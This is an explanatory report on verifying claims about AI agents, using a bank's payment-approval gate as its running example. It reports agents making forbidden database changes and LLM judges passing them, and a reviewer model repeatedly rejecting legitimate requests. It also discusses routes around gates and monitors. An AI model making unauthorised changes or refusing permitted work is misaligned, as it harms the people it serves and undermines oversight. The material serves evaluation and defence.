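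If these events were independent, sensitive data from file A would survive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. But the tool may fail on exactly the kind of data that file A contains. The chance that two events both happen can be as high as the smaller of their probabilities, here 0.1. The chance that at least one of two events happens can be as high as their sum. The highest possible risk is therefore

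min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 30%

If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, it would allow the transfer under the first calculation and block it under the second. For longer sequences, the exact limit takes too long to calculate, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that they prove is never below the exact limit.

Tests of the method used 574 sequences of agent actions from two benchmarks, Intercode-NL2Bash and ATBench. The method blocked every sequence that the exact calculation would have blocked, and at least 98% of its blocks matched that calculation. Each check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. The classifier scores were random numbers, so the results show that the approximation is accurate, but not how often a real agent would leak data. In long sequences, the upper limit can approach 100% even when each step carries little risk, and the gate would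 then block nearly everything.

The limit is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. The bank can estimate these from invoices it already knows to be genuine or forged. For instance, if the classifier made no mistakes on 1,000 forgeries, the bank could be 95% confident that the classifier's error rate on similar forgeries was below 0.3%. But Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't influence the errors. A forger can do so by rewriting an invoice until the classifier accepts it, and the bank would then be receiving forgeries unlike those in the test.

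### Advertised accuracy and independent tests

Commercial products also combine exact and uncertain steps. Amazon Web Services advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for its Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a model's answers with a company's written policies. The software translates the policy and the answer into logic, and a solver checks whether they agree. As with Rashie's compliance gate, the translation can be wrong even though the solver is exact.

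"Up to 99%" is also a best case, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail. For the bank, passing a wrong answer could mean a lost payment, and rejecting a right one could mean a delayed payment. The bank should ask for both error rates, measured on its own policies by someone other than Amazon.

The test results for the research systems Progent, AgentSpec, ePCA and Proof of Execution all come from the people who designed them. Peters-Gill and colleagues' study of CaMeL is closer to an outside test, although Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote it, had also helped design CaMeL. The study found a new attack and a considerable loss of task success.

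## Gathering evidence and having it checked independently

The bank needs an independent evaluator to help it decide whether to rely on the payment agent's €10,000 rule, because the designers' own tests are not enough to decide this. An independent evaluator checks a claim and reports findings that the vendor does not control.

### The evaluator's procedure

1. Get the exact statement. The vendor writes down what it guarantees, for which version of the software, against which attackers and on what assumptions.
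2. Read the specification and its definitions. The evaluator checks that the formal rule means what the bank means, including what counts as one payment and what counts as an approval.
3. Rebuild the software. The evaluator compiles the source code that reviewers have read, then compares its hash with the hash of the program on the bank's server. The comparison has to include the settings, because a correct gate with a limit of €1,000,000 enforces the wrong rule. If the build isn't reproducible, the bank can install the evaluator's copy.
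4. Run the checker on valid and deliberately invalid cases. The gate should pass an approved payment of €12,000. It should refuse the same payment if the approval is missing, names another account or has already served for an earlier payment. For a cryptographic proof, the evaluator changes one token of the reply or one digit of the commitment, and the verifier should reject the result. If there are two verifiers, as with FlashProve, both should receive every altered proof.
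5. Test the assumptions. The evaluator tries to bypass the gate, change its rules and forge an approval.
6. Monitor for change. The bank compares the hashes every day and matches every large transfer in its ledger to an approval. A new model, tool or payment route means repeating the steps it affects.
7. Publish the result with its limits. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposes that evaluators publish enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it.

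The first two steps require only documents, but the third requires source code and the fifth a working copy of the system. If a vendor refuses to provide either, the published result should list the steps the evaluator could not carry out. The invalid cases in step 4 are easy to leave out because a demonstration looks complete without them, but Trail of Bits concluded that testing such cases would have caught many of the flaws in WhatsApp's TEE-based service.

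### What a machine-checked proof leaves to a reader

When Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that Lean can't check whether the formal model matches the program or whether the theorem expresses what people wanted.

In an example from the benchmark FaithformBench, researchers gave an AI translator a false step of algebra: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The translator wrote the step in Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. A proof of it would be correct but would cover only a case that never occurs.

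An evaluator can find many such errors without following the proof itself:

- Ask for an example that meets all the theorem's premises. For the gate, this might be an approved payment of €12,000.
- Break the program on purpose, for instance by raising the limit to €20,000. If the proof still goes through, the theorem doesn't cover the limit.
- Have Lean list the axioms that the theorem depends on. The list reveals any step that the author left unproved.
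- Run the formal model and the real program on the same generated payments and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this method, called differential fuzzing. It doesn't prove that the two agree, but it finds some translation errors cheaply.

After that, somebody who knows the bank's payments still has to read the definitions, because a mathematician might not notice that "amount" leaves out a fee, or that "employee" includes people who left last year.

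Until recently, writing proofs was the most laborious part of verification. Langley (2026) reports in *We have proof automation now* that the engineers who verified seL4, a small operating system core, spent about ten times as long on proving as on designing and programming. They wrote more than 20 times as many lines of proof as of C code. Langley expects language models to take over much of this work, because the form of a proof hardly matters once the statement it proves is right.

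Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, observe that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models, and the studies they cite support this. In one, an AI agent wrote Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Of these, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software systems and scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. When the researchers asked Claude to describe part of Etcd, a database program, its description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. It was essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses.

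A long proof is weak evidence that the vendor was careful. Asking a second model to review the specification helps only partly. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, such reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. The evaluator's time is best spent on the definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

### How far testing can go

Nobody can prove that a classifier recognises forged invoices, so the evaluator has to test it. If a system fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with spot checks on a provider. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

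(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

A bound of one in a million therefore requires about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the evaluator would need about 4.7 million trials for the same bound.

At ten seconds per invoice, three million trials would take almost a year on one copy of the agent, or three and a half days on a hundred copies. Finding three million realistic invoices with known correct answers is harder. Even if the agent passed, a bank that pays a million invoices a year could have about one failure a year at the failure rate the test allows.

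The trials must also be independent. Giving a deterministic agent the same invoice a thousand times counts as only one trial. In an experiment reported in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), customer-service agents without safeguards made a forbidden change to a database in 11.1% of 540 sessions. If the sessions had been independent, the 95% interval would be about 8.5% to 13.8%. But they were repetitions of only 90 tasks, and Im's interval, which allows for this, is 6.1% to 16.5%, about as wide as 140 independent sessions would give.

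The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test, and attackers choose different ones. Suppose that one wording in ten million makes the agent pay the wrong account. Three million random trials would probably miss it, but a fraudster who found it could put it in every invoice, and the agent would fail on all of them even though the test result was accurate. An evaluator who hires people to attack the system can report what those people tried and how long it took, but can't derive a failure rate for future attackers from this.

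A change in use has a similar effect. An agent tested on Dutch invoices may read "12,500" as twelve and a half, because the Dutch use a comma as the decimal sign. On an Irish invoice, the same characters mean twelve thousand five hundred. If 5% of the bank's invoices start coming from Ireland, the old trials provide no evidence about that 5%, and the agent could get all of those invoices wrong. The evaluator therefore has to publish the mix of cases it tested along with the bound.

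### When evaluators disagree about the same runs

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. Im's study was mainly about whether automated evaluators do. Agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini handled simulated requests to an airline and a shop, with and without safeguards, for a total of 2,160 sessions. Im scored every session in four ways:

- The benchmark's answer key compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones.
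- A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript and passes or fails the session.
- The same model does this with the company's policy in its prompt.
- A simple rule compares whether the task called for a change to the data with whether the agent made one.

When the model judged a session twice without the policy, its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the answer key on only 56.2% of sessions, and passed 929 of the 1,007 sessions marked as failures in the key. In one session that it passed, the agent cancelled a flight booking against the airline's policy, and the conversation ended politely.

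To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 sessions by hand without seeing the automated scores. They found 11 sessions with a forbidden change and 55 that were fully correct. Im then gave the judges the full transcripts and added a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct sessions failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
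| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Answer key | 0 | 9 |

With the policy, the stronger judge caught every forbidden change but also failed most of the correct sessions. The simple rule's perfect score in the first column is less impressive because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task called for no change, which is almost exactly what the rule checks. The rule also missed 25 sessions in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time. At the bank, it would catch a payment made when none was called for, but not a payment sent to the wrong account.

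Eleven cases is a small sample, both labellers work for the same organisation, and newer models may be better judges. Still, the bank should ask who or what decided that a vendor's test runs had succeeded. If a judge detects only one in eleven forbidden changes, the bound after *n* passes is about 33/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

The two human labellers also disagreed with each other about policy compliance. They gave the same answer in 65% of sessions, and in 74% after agreeing on a narrower criterion. "The agent follows our policy" is therefore too vague to test, and the bank would do better to test separate rules, such as the one about €10,000.

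Im's safeguards also needed testing. One was a language model that reviewed each change before the agent made it, but it did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one session that Im traced, the reviewer repeatedly rejected a legitimate request because the text it received lacked the order's status. The software cut the record off after 800 characters, and the status began at character 950. The evaluator's valid cases should therefore include long and untidy records as well as short ones.

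### Assurance cases

By now the evaluator has proofs, hashes, test results and some untested assumptions. An assurance case organises them into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. If the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. For the bank, the main claim is that no transfer above €10,000 goes out without a named employee's approval. It depends on four others:

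| Supporting claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's code refuses every such transfer | A machine-checked proof whose definitions an outsider has read | Whether the definitions cover split payments |
| The bank runs that code with the right settings | Matching hashes every day | Changes between two checks |
| Every transfer passes through the gate | A search for other routes and a daily comparison with the ledger | Routes nobody has found or used |
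| Nobody can forge an approval | Two weeks of attempts by hired attackers | More skilled attackers and stolen phones |

The argument is that if all four claims hold, a large transfer can't avoid the gate, and the gate won't pass it without a genuine approval. Setting out the claims separately makes the weak points visible. Even if the evaluator is 95% confident in each claim and the four are independent, the confidence that all of them hold is only 81%.

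An assurance case can also make people overconfident. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the danger, partly because those responsible had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. The bank can reduce this risk by having someone other than the case's author look for reasons why the claim might be false.

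### What existing standards require

ISO/IEC 24029 is the international standard on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, from 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods to prove that a network's output stays within limits when its input changes. It does not set a minimum level of robustness. The bank could use it for a small fraud classifier, and the vendor would then have to state the range of inputs and the property proved. It would be much less useful for an agent that reads invoices and calls tools.

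Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) fits the gate better. It is a framework for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards and operating systems. The vendor usually writes a document called the security target, which defines the product's boundary, the threats, the assumptions and the security requirements. An accredited laboratory examines the product against this document, and a national body issues the certificate. The seven assurance levels range from basic functional testing to formal verification of the design.

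A higher level means a more thorough examination, not stricter security requirements. In 2002, Windows 2000 received a certificate at level 4 for requirements that assumed well-managed and non-hostile users. The certificate was correct, but it gave little reassurance to anyone whose computer was exposed to internet attackers. The bank should read the security target's assumptions before the level. It should also check the version, because a certificate doesn't automatically cover later updates.

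Standards for AI systems as a whole are less specific. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a draft for an international standard on testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. It would provide a general framework for designing tests but would not prescribe methods, partly because they change so quickly. A vendor could follow such a standard and still choose a weak test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, has published best-practice guidance and calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption.

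### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, now have much the same access as its own employees. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

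METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how such terms can work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also had enough independence to publish a disagreement with Anthropic. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

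Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The fee may not make a company of Accenture's size dependent on Anthropic, but it gives Accenture a reason to keep the client. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

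OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- Its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and selected internal evaluations.
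- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation receives the full version.
- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

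Transluce says this access is not comparable to the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because the public won't learn what Transluce finds about them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can also publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

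Critics object that the scope is too small. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She argues that talking to employees helps evaluators find what they have overlooked. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

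In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord is not binding, so a company that misses a deadline would not be breaking the law.

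### Whether these arrangements test technical guarantees

Outside reviewers mostly don't test claims that an AI system's behaviour is proved or enforced. METR reviewed a company's assessment of its own risks. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour, and Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI's programme also covers safeguards and monitoring systems, which comes closest to testing an enforced rule. None of these assignments includes rebuilding a program, reading a theorem's definitions or matching the model on a server to a published commitment. The accord's auditors might do these checks if the January standards require them.

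An evaluator with employee-like access at Anthropic could compare FlashProve's formal model with the program that runs. European regulators may get similar access under a draft EU rule for evaluations of general-purpose models, which the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, commented on in April. The draft specifies access to weights, hosting infrastructure and the state of running systems, as well as every level of access that a provider gives its own employees. With the weights, a regulator could rerun requests and recalculate commitments.

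Outside evaluators have good reason to concentrate on behaviour and risk, because the possible harm is much greater than that of a wrongly approved payment. But the methods for evaluating these are less settled. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature when companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. The bank's €10,000 rule is such a claim, and an evaluator could test it now.

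The bank can't expect METR or the accord's auditors to do this, particularly if its vendor is a smaller company that has signed nothing. It would have to write the terms into its own contract, including access to the source code, build instructions and a test copy of the system, notice of every change, and the evaluator's right to publish failures and refusals.

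## Choosing a method for a given claim

The bank's contract must also specify the evidence the vendor will supply for each of its three claims: that the approved model wrote every reply, that identical inputs produce identical drafts, and that no payment above €10,000 goes out without approval. The table compares the methods the bank could ask for.

| Method | Statement it establishes | Whom the bank trusts | Who can check | Cost | Most likely gap |
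|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable inference | Equal listed inputs give equal outputs | Whoever records the inputs | Anyone who can set every input | From under 1% more running time to a 74% loss of throughput | An input missing from the list |
| Re-execution | The reply fits these weights, exactly or within a tolerance | Whoever reruns the request | Anyone with the weights | A fifth to a third of generation, per reply checked | Small changes within the tolerance |
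| Cryptographic proof | The committed model produced this reply or token | The checking program and the source of the commitment | Anyone with the proof and the commitment | Roughly 50 to 90 times inference | A commitment to a model nobody evaluated |
| Hardware attestation | The approved software started in a genuine TEE | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine, and the software inside | Anyone with the maker's certificates and the published hash | About 5–10% more delay, by a seller's figure | Files or settings outside the measurement |
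| Formal verification of a network | No input in a stated set gives a forbidden output | The verification tool and whoever defined the set | Anyone with the weights and the tool | Seconds to minutes per property for many small networks | Real inputs outside the set |
| Policy gate | No action that breaks the written rules passes | The gate's code and whoever holds the credentials | Anyone who can inspect the code and the routes | Milliseconds per action for simple rules | A route around the gate |

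Re-execution, cryptographic proofs and attestation are the only methods that are alternatives to one another, because all three concern which model ran. If the bank asks about the €10,000 rule and the vendor offers a proof of inference, the proof may be sound but irrelevant to the question.

### Claim by claim

The bank needs a policy gate to enforce the €10,000 rule. Evidence about the model doesn't help, because even the approved model may draft a forbidden payment. The bank should run the gate on its own server and keep the payment credentials there. It can then inspect the machine directly, so it doesn't need an attestation. Another reason to put the rule outside the model is that, according to Ansari, fine-tuning removes safeguards inside a model but controls outside it can survive.

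For repeatability, the bank needs a deterministic serving mode, a complete record of inputs, and repeated tests of the vendor's own model under changing load. A vendor that serves Sable's integer model already meets most of this requirement, because integer sums are the same in any order, but it still has to keep the seed and the tool results.

The identity claim is harder, and the right method depends on who has the weights and who runs the model:

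- If the model is open, the bank can rerun a random sample itself and ask for Sable proofs of the drafts that matter most.
- If the vendor runs a model with secret weights, the bank can require an attestation for every reply. An evaluator who has access to the weights can rerun a sample, or the vendor can supply FlashProve proofs.
- If the vendor passes invoices to another company's model, the bank needs evidence from that company.

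The last case is easy to miss. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a user who hosts an AI agent in one of Amazon's TEEs and checks that it runs exactly the intended software. The agent sends its prompts to Claude through Anthropic's interface, outside the TEE. The attestation is correct, but it covers only the program that forwards the prompts. If a bank's vendor worked this way, the bank would have a valid attestation but no evidence about which model had processed its invoices.

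### What a million requests a day would cost

A large bank could reach a million model requests a day, because one invoice may involve dozens. At 110 tokens per second, a FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 9.3 seconds of GPU time. Proving every request would therefore need

1,000,000 × 9.3 s ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 108 GPUs

running day and night, and a 1% sample would need about one. Solberg puts a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, which comes to about $64,000 a day for every request and $640 for a 1% sample. The proofs also take up space, and somebody has to check them.

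| Per day | FlashProve, all | FlashProve, 1% | Sable, all | Sable, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs for proving | 108 | 1 | 1,070 | 11 |
| Size of the proofs | 18.8 TB | 188 GB | 141 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Processor cores for checking | 243 | 2 to 3 | 220 | 2 to 3 |

The table can help with budgeting, but it does not rank the systems, because they prove different things at different lengths. Assuming an H100 also costs $2.50 an hour, FlashProve's 108 GPUs would cost about $6,500 a day. That is a tenth of Sable's price, but FlashProve's default setting checks only one token per request.

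The FlashProve figures also assume that the vendor proves requests in batches of 24. If it proved one request at a time, at the 17 tokens per second Razzaq reports, it would need about 680 GPUs instead of 108. Sable's price falls to 4.4 cents when four requests share a proof, but the four prompts must be the same length, and so must the four replies. Whoever checks the proof also has to see all four requests, which is acceptable for four of the bank's own invoices but not for invoices from four different customers.

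Full coverage would use up a FlashProve commitment in a little over two weeks, while a 1% sample would take more than four years.

Pogorelec gives FlashProve's overhead as about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, so proving even 1% of requests adds about 72% to the GPU time of serving. Re-executing 1% of replies adds at most about a third of one percent to the compute needed to generate them all. Ong and colleagues' fingerprint format uses 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for 1,024 new tokens, compared with 18.8 MB for a FlashProve proof. MATS, a research and training programme in AI safety, lists an open-source version of the DiFR fingerprint check for vLLM.

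### What the sample would catch

Suppose the vendor substitutes a cheaper model for 0.1% of replies and the bank checks 10,000 at random. If every check of a substituted reply exposes it, the spot-check formula gives

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

A one-token proof is a weaker check because the cheaper model often picks the same token as the approved one. If the proof exposes only a fifth of the substitutions it examines, the chance of detection per check falls to 0.0002, and the overall chance of catching the vendor falls to about 86%. The one-fifth is an assumption, and the bank would have to measure the real share on its own drafts.

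A single check could be much less likely to expose a subtle substitution. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original at 95.5% of positions. If a one-token check exposed the substitution only at the other 4.5%, 10,000 checks would have about a 36% chance of catching the vendor. A week of such samples would raise that to about 96%. So the bank can use weak checks against a vendor that cheats steadily, as long as the bank keeps checking.

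To guard against a single forged draft, the bank should choose which drafts to check rather than sample them at random. If 2,000 drafts a day are above €10,000, proving them all with Sable would cost about $128 a day. With FlashProve, the vendor could prove only the tokens in the account number and amount. These might take up 20 tokens per draft, so the vendor would need between four and five GPUs to produce 40,000 one-token proofs a day. Each invoice and draft would still have to fit within FlashProve's length limit.

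### How published comparisons rank the methods

Most published comparisons come from people who are proposing a method of their own, and the rankings differ accordingly.

*VeriLLM* (2025) considers networks in which strangers' computers run a model for pay. It rejects exact checking as infeasible because floating-point results vary between machines. That objection is now much weaker, since researchers in 2026 got bit-for-bit identical replies from three types of GPU in most of their tests. *VeriLLM* also rejects having several machines repeat the work, partly because of the cost and partly because of the "verifier's dilemma". If cheating is rare, a paid checker who approves everything without looking is nearly always right and saves the cost of the computation. This dilemma still applies to a firm that the bank pays to rerun requests. The bank could deal with it by including some replies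 that it knows to be wrong and seeing whether the firm reports them.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) favour sampling a few values from the computation. They consider it infeasible for customers to re-run large models, and they reject full proofs because these take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. FlashProve has since cut proving to seconds of GPU time for a model with 400 billion weights, though that figure covers only one token.

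In *Maverick* (2026), a checking system unrelated to the Llama 4 model of that name, the customer's computer checks the matrix-vector multiplications that the server runs, so the server does nothing beyond inference. *Maverick* contrasts this with FlashProve, which needs about a minute to prove one token without batching. The customer's computer needs up to 7 GB of memory and spends about 1.5 seconds per request on a preparatory step. The method would suit a bank that wants every reply checked and has spare computers.

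*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes building verification on techniques that let a server compute on data it can't read. The paper acknowledges that these techniques add significant overhead, so the verification is probably "cheap" only for customers who would accept that overhead for the privacy anyway.

The sharpest disagreement is over what a proof should cover exactly. Solberg ranks cryptographic proofs above the alternatives because they rest on cryptographic assumptions alone, and anyone can check them at any later time without the weights. He says approximate checks of floating-point inference address a different question. Song replies, in effect, that exact proofs cover the wrong model, an integer substitute that drifts from the one providers actually serve. Each has identified a real weakness in the other's approach. For the bank,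 exactness matters more, because a vendor could change an account number and stay well within Song's default tolerance.

Ansari's study for regulators rates mechanisms by readiness, not strength, as "currently deployable", "near-term" (two to three years), "requires R&D" (five to ten years) or "speculative". The top rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology in production, not that the technology is good enough for regulation. A second rater assessed seven of the twenty mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating. The other two were verification mechanisms, and the second rater was more cautious about both.

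Ansari assumed an adversary wherever the academic sources didn't discuss one, but still found that the readiness ratings hold only when the deployer cooperates. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to the identity claim, where the deployer is the bank's vendor and is suspected of cheating.

### Hardware now, proofs later?

Gloria Z, who wrote the study during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a good case for starting with hardware. Current TEEs run ordinary server software, and Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have built AI products on them because customers want privacy. An auditor's check is much like the one a customer's software already makes, so a regulator could add its requirements to systems companies have already built for profit, such as requiring all inference to pass through safety filters without anyone reading users' chats. When Gloria Z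 wrote in June 2026, cryptographic proofs slowed inference by "several orders of magnitude".

Proofs have improved quickly, but FlashProve and Sable still can't prove a whole reply exactly while keeping the weights secret. For a closed model, attestation is the only one of the three methods that can cover every reply with little overhead and without sharing the weights.

A drawback of TEEs is that the customer's check ends with a certificate from the chip maker, which shows that the signing key belongs to one of the maker's chips. The customer still has to trust that the maker issued keys only to genuine chips and that those chips work as documented. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem with TEEs. The largest models also don't fit in a single TEE, so the connections between TEEs have to be secured too.

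Depending on a few manufacturers also concentrates the risk. One flaw can undermine the attestations of a whole product line, including those the bank has already filed as evidence. A mistake in a proof system can do similar damage, but outsiders can inspect its equations and code more easily than the inside of a chip.

How much this matters depends on the adversary. Rival governments checking compliance with an AI agreement might reasonably refuse to rely on chips from the other side's companies. The bank is worried about a vendor that wants to save money. That vendor can't make Intel sign false certificates, but it can tamper with machines it owns, so the bank should insist on machines that a separate cloud company guards.

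Regulators can't wait for proofs of inference to replace hardware-based checks, because a proof doesn't identify the chip that did the work. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify compliance with AI pacing requirements, and Razzaq lists confirming that hardware is serving inference among their uses. But a company could produce proofs for its replies on one set of machines and train a new model on another, so inspectors would still need evidence about the machines.

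### A combined design for the payment agent

Suppose the vendor runs its own model and keeps the weights secret. The following combination covers all three claims:

| Claim | Before a payment | Afterwards | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The bank's software checks the attestation before it sends the invoice | An evaluator with access to the weights reruns 1% of requests | A flaw in the chip or the approved software that affects very few replies |
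| Repeatability | The attested settings switch on deterministic serving | Each rerun has to match character for character | A tool result missing from the record |
| €10,000 rule | The bank's gate refuses any large payment without a matching approval | The bank compares its ledger with the approvals | A payment route nobody has found |

Deterministic serving lets the evaluator require reruns to match exactly, so the vendor can't hide small changes within a tolerance. The reruns don't require trust in the chip maker, so they can expose a vendor that has defeated the attestation and cheats regularly.

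The gate can also refuse any draft without a valid attestation. Otherwise, the bank might not discover that an attestation was missing or false until weeks after the payment. The program that checks attestations is much longer than a comparison with €10,000, so it should run separately and send the gate a signed yes or no. This keeps the gate short enough to examine thoroughly.

With an open model, the bank could replace the attestation with Sable proofs for large payments. The gate would hold each large payment for about two minutes while the vendor made the proof and the bank checked it. The bank would have to accept the integer model's lower accuracy, and a sample of the smaller payments would still need checking.

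If the bank can afford only one part at first, it should build the gate, which limits the damage even if the vendor has lied about the model. The gate wouldn't stop wrong payments below €10,000, so the bank could set a lower limit until it has built the other parts.
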